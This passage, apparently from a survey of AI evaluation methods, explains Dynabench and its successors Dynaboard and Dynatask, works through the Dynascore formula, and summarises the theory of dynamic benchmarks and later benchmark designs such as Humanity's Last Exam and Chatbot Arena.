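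A more basic limitation is that Dynabench has to decide immediately whether the model is wrong, which is easy when the output is a label or a span of text and hard when it is an essay. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the person who wrote the question whether the model's answer is good enough, or turning the task into multiple choice. This problem matters more now that people mostly use language models to write free text.

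Renewing a test is expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about \$1.00 to write and check, compared with \$0.64 for a checked MultiNLI example and \$0.50 for a checked SNLI one. An adversarial test would therefore have to stay useful about one and a half times as long as a MultiNLI-style test of the same size to be equally good value. Better models are harder to fool, so examples cost more with each round and the test has to stay useful even longer.

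### Running every model on every test

When a test adds a new round or measure, older models have no scores for it. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by having researchers submit the model itself, whereas most leaderboards accept a model's predictions or self-reported results. Dynaboard runs every model on the same data and the same kind of virtual machine, and it can run older models again when the test changes. Developers also can't choose which results to publish.

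Besides a main score such as accuracy or F1, Dynaboard measures speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. For fairness, it replaces words, such as "he" with "they" or "James" with "Jamal", and counts how often the prediction stays the same. For robustness, it mostly introduces spelling errors and small paraphrases. These changes test a narrower kind of robustness than Dynabench was built to test, since no person is searching for a weakness.

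Dynaboard also still uses fixed tests. Its NLI ranking combines SNLI, MultiNLI and the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, with each dataset weighted equally. It also runs models on HANS, but leaves the result out of the ranking.

### Accuracy against speed: a worked example

To combine the measures, Dynaboard converts each one into points of accuracy. It sorts the models by accuracy and looks at each pair of neighbors, $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. For a measure $M$, such as speed, the average exchange rate is

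$$r_M = \text{average of } \left|\frac{M(x_i) - M(x_{i+1})}{\text{acc}(x_i) - \text{acc}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

The combined score, called the Dynascore, is then a weighted sum:

$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M \frac{M(x)}{r_M}$$

For accuracy itself, $r_M$ is 1. By default, accuracy gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest.

Suppose a leaderboard scores two models on only accuracy and speed. Model A is 90% accurate and handles 5 examples per second, while Model B is 80% accurate and handles 10. They differ by 5 examples per second and 10 points of accuracy, so $r = 5/10 = 0.5$. With equal weights, A scores $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 5/0.5 = 50$, and B scores $0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 10/0.5 = 50$.

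| Weight on accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 66 | 62 |
| 30% | 34 | 38 |

The formula uses the differences between the models on the board to set how much speed makes up for a given loss of accuracy. With only two models, the faster one's extra speed therefore always exactly offsets its lower accuracy, and the two tie at equal weights. The user has to change the weights to choose between them.

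Adding a third model also breaks the tie. If model C is 75% accurate and handles 20 examples per second, the average exchange rate rises to 1.25, and A leads B by 47 to 44. If C handles only 10.5 examples per second, the rate falls to 0.3, and B leads A by 56.7 to 53.3. So the order of A and B can depend on an unrelated model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models join the board and describe the default exchange rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

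On the real leaderboards, the most accurate model, DeBERTa, came first on all four tasks. At the bottom of the sentiment leaderboard, a program that always guesses the most common label scored 57.94 with the default weights, ahead of FastText with 57.39, although its main score was 35.9 and FastText's was 53.3. The program gets 100 for both fairness and robustness because it ignores its input, so changing a name or misspelling a word never changes its answer.

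### Opening the platform to other researchers

At first, adding a task required months of programming with the Dynabench team. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this work to writing a short configuration file. After an administrator approves a proposed task, its organizer specifies the input and output types, the measures for ranking models, and the instructions for writers. The system then builds pages for writing and checking examples, with or without a model in the loop, and a leaderboard where others can upload models. Organizers recruit and pay their own workers, and can run models on their own server.

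By then, Dynabench had hosted 24 tasks and collected 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers. One group had people write questions about images to fool a model, but several tasks involved no adversarial writing. A machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the platform's leaderboard and collected no data there. In an image-labelling task, participants uploaded training data, and the platform trained a model on each submission.

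Thrush and colleagues count 38 rounds of data collection, or about 1.6 per task. The four original tasks had already gone through 13 rounds by 2021, which leaves at most 25 for the other 20 tasks. Dynatask made it much easier to start a renewable test, but few organizers seem to have renewed theirs often.

### Would more rounds keep helping?

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied this question mathematically. Their model has a set of all relevant examples, $\mathcal{D}$, and starting data $\mathcal{D}_0$. In each round, researchers train a model $h_t$ on the current data $\mathcal{D}_t$, and annotators then supply the distribution of its mistakes, $E_t$. The next round's data mixes the starting data with all the mistakes so far:

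$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \text{mix}(\mathcal{D}_0, E_0, E_1, \dots, E_t)$$

The final prediction is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

The theory rests on generous assumptions: some perfect classifier exists, researchers always reach an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the current data, and annotators find all of a model's mistakes in their true proportions. It also does not account for the limits of finite datasets.

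If training were perfect, three rounds would be enough. No model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any example, and a majority vote among them would always be correct.

Now suppose $\epsilon$ is 1%, the starting data represents all relevant examples, and each mixture gives its parts equal weight:

- The first model is wrong on at most 1% of examples.
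- The second trains on data of which half is the first model's mistakes. Since its total error is at most 1%, it repeats at most 2% of those mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most 0.02% of all examples.
- The third trains on three equal parts and repeats at most 3% of either earlier model's mistakes. The second model may be wrong on up to 2% of all examples, so the third overlaps with the first on at most 0.03% and with the second on at most 0.06%.

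The majority vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most $0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11\%$ of examples. In general, the bound is $11\epsilon^2$, which for small $\epsilon$ is much lower than the single-round bound of $\epsilon$.

More rounds don't improve the guarantee in the same way, because each earlier set of mistakes becomes a smaller share of the data. With 100 equal parts, a model could get one part entirely wrong and still have a total error of 1%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the parts, there are cases where the majority vote's error remains at least $\epsilon^2/8$. This is what they mean by saying that progress can stall after three rounds.

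Wrong or arbitrary labels make the problem worse. No model can learn to predict randomly assigned labels, so annotators keep finding "mistakes" on those examples. If the share of such examples is larger than $\epsilon$, they eventually make up a substantial part of the collected data, and models may get worse on the other examples.

The paper also describes a better but more complicated design. It runs three rounds and combines the resulting models by majority vote. It then treats that combination as one model and repeats the process twice, using the combinations' mistakes. If the starting data is representative, this lowers the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$, but it takes nine rounds in a fixed sequence. Another layer would take 27 rounds, more than any study had run.

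### How far the theory reaches

The lower bound shows only that a bad sequence of models is possible. To see whether bad sequences occur in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. They kept only examples that one model had classified correctly, so that a perfect solution existed, and in each round they increased the weight of the new model's mistakes. In 50 runs on SNLI and 100 on CIFAR-10, the average error did not reach zero, even after many rounds. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

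No people took part in these simulations, and every "new" example came from the existing dataset. Real writers might help more if they invent kinds of questions that the dataset lacks. They may also help less than the theory assumes, since they don't find all of a model's mistakes or sample them evenly.

The result is also consistent with the study by Wallace and colleagues, in which adversarial data kept improving a model over 20 rounds. After the last round, the model still got about 16% of the test wrong. If $\epsilon$ were 20%, the theoretical floor of $\epsilon^2/8$ would be 0.5%, so the model still had plenty of room to improve. The theory describes how the guaranteed error shrinks when $\epsilon$ is small and does not predict that accuracy will stop rising after the third round of a real project.

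It also doesn't show whether a renewed test compares models fairly. Shirali and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether it leads to more accurate models, and leave robustness to later work. They point out that keeping test data separate from training data gives fixed tests a basic statistical justification, while dynamic tests had no comparable theory. Hardt, however, considers current benchmarks fundamentally broken but possible to fix, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

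### What became of Dynabench

In July 2022, a workshop in Seattle on dynamic adversarial data collection included a competition in which teams submitted 100 questions through Dynabench and tried to fool a question-answering model as often as possible. Romero Diaz and colleagues formed one of the teams.

Sam Bowman titled his invited talk "Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks". In the abstract, printed in ACL's *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), he accepts adversarial collection for training data, for finding failures and for live comparisons between models. He objects to saving the examples as a fixed test for future models because, as he and Dahl had argued a year earlier, such a test covers the task poorly and distorts rankings. This is a serious problem for Dynabench's plan to keep old rounds, because keeping them is also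 how Dynabench protects against forgetting.

Facebook's researchers handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for MLPerf, a set of tests of computer hardware for machine learning. Two projects used the platform without depending on people to fool a model. MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a series of competitions to find better training and test data. Dynabench hosted the DataPerf leaderboards in 2023, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, used Dynabench for all submissions because they wanted a leaderboard that would stay open after the competition, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

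MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf teams into one working group. The plans on the group's page, *Data-centric ML*, include adding three new Dynabench tasks a year, improving support for large language models, and finding "a sustainable funding model". In 2026, the MLCommons home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, listed twelve benchmarks but not Dynabench. The omission doesn't mean Dynabench has closed, since it is a platform for hosting benchmarks and belongs to a working group. But it has not become the field's standard way of testing models.

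### Later designs that keep part of the idea

Humanity's Last Exam selects hard examples but does not repeat the rounds of collection. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes it as a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, created because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. The organizers admitted only questions that leading models had failed. This solved the problem of near-ceiling scores only temporarily. The best reported score on the text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% by September 2026.

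Part of this rise may reflect how the questions were selected, as with other tests filtered against particular models. But a rise of 48 points is too large to dismiss, and it shows how quickly models can improve on a test that starts out extremely hard. Selecting new questions against current models would restore the difficulty, but the organizers would face the same problems of cost and comparison as Dynabench.

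Other tests are renewed with questions that aren't designed to fool models. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) classes LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as tests based on a cutoff date. They use material that appeared after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorized the answers. This avoids the problem of leaked questions, which a fixed test can't prevent once it is public. It does not make the questions harder, and a shortcut that worked on last month's questions will probably work on this month's.

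Live voting sites such as Chatbot Arena renew the test with every visitor. A user types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking. This method has no answer key to leak and no maximum score to reach, and it works for free text, which was difficult to handle in Dynabench. But users mostly ask what they want to know and have no particular reason to look for a model's weaknesses. If both models handle a request well, the vote may depend on style. If both make the same convincing mistake, the user may not notice, whereas in Dynabench other people check the answer.
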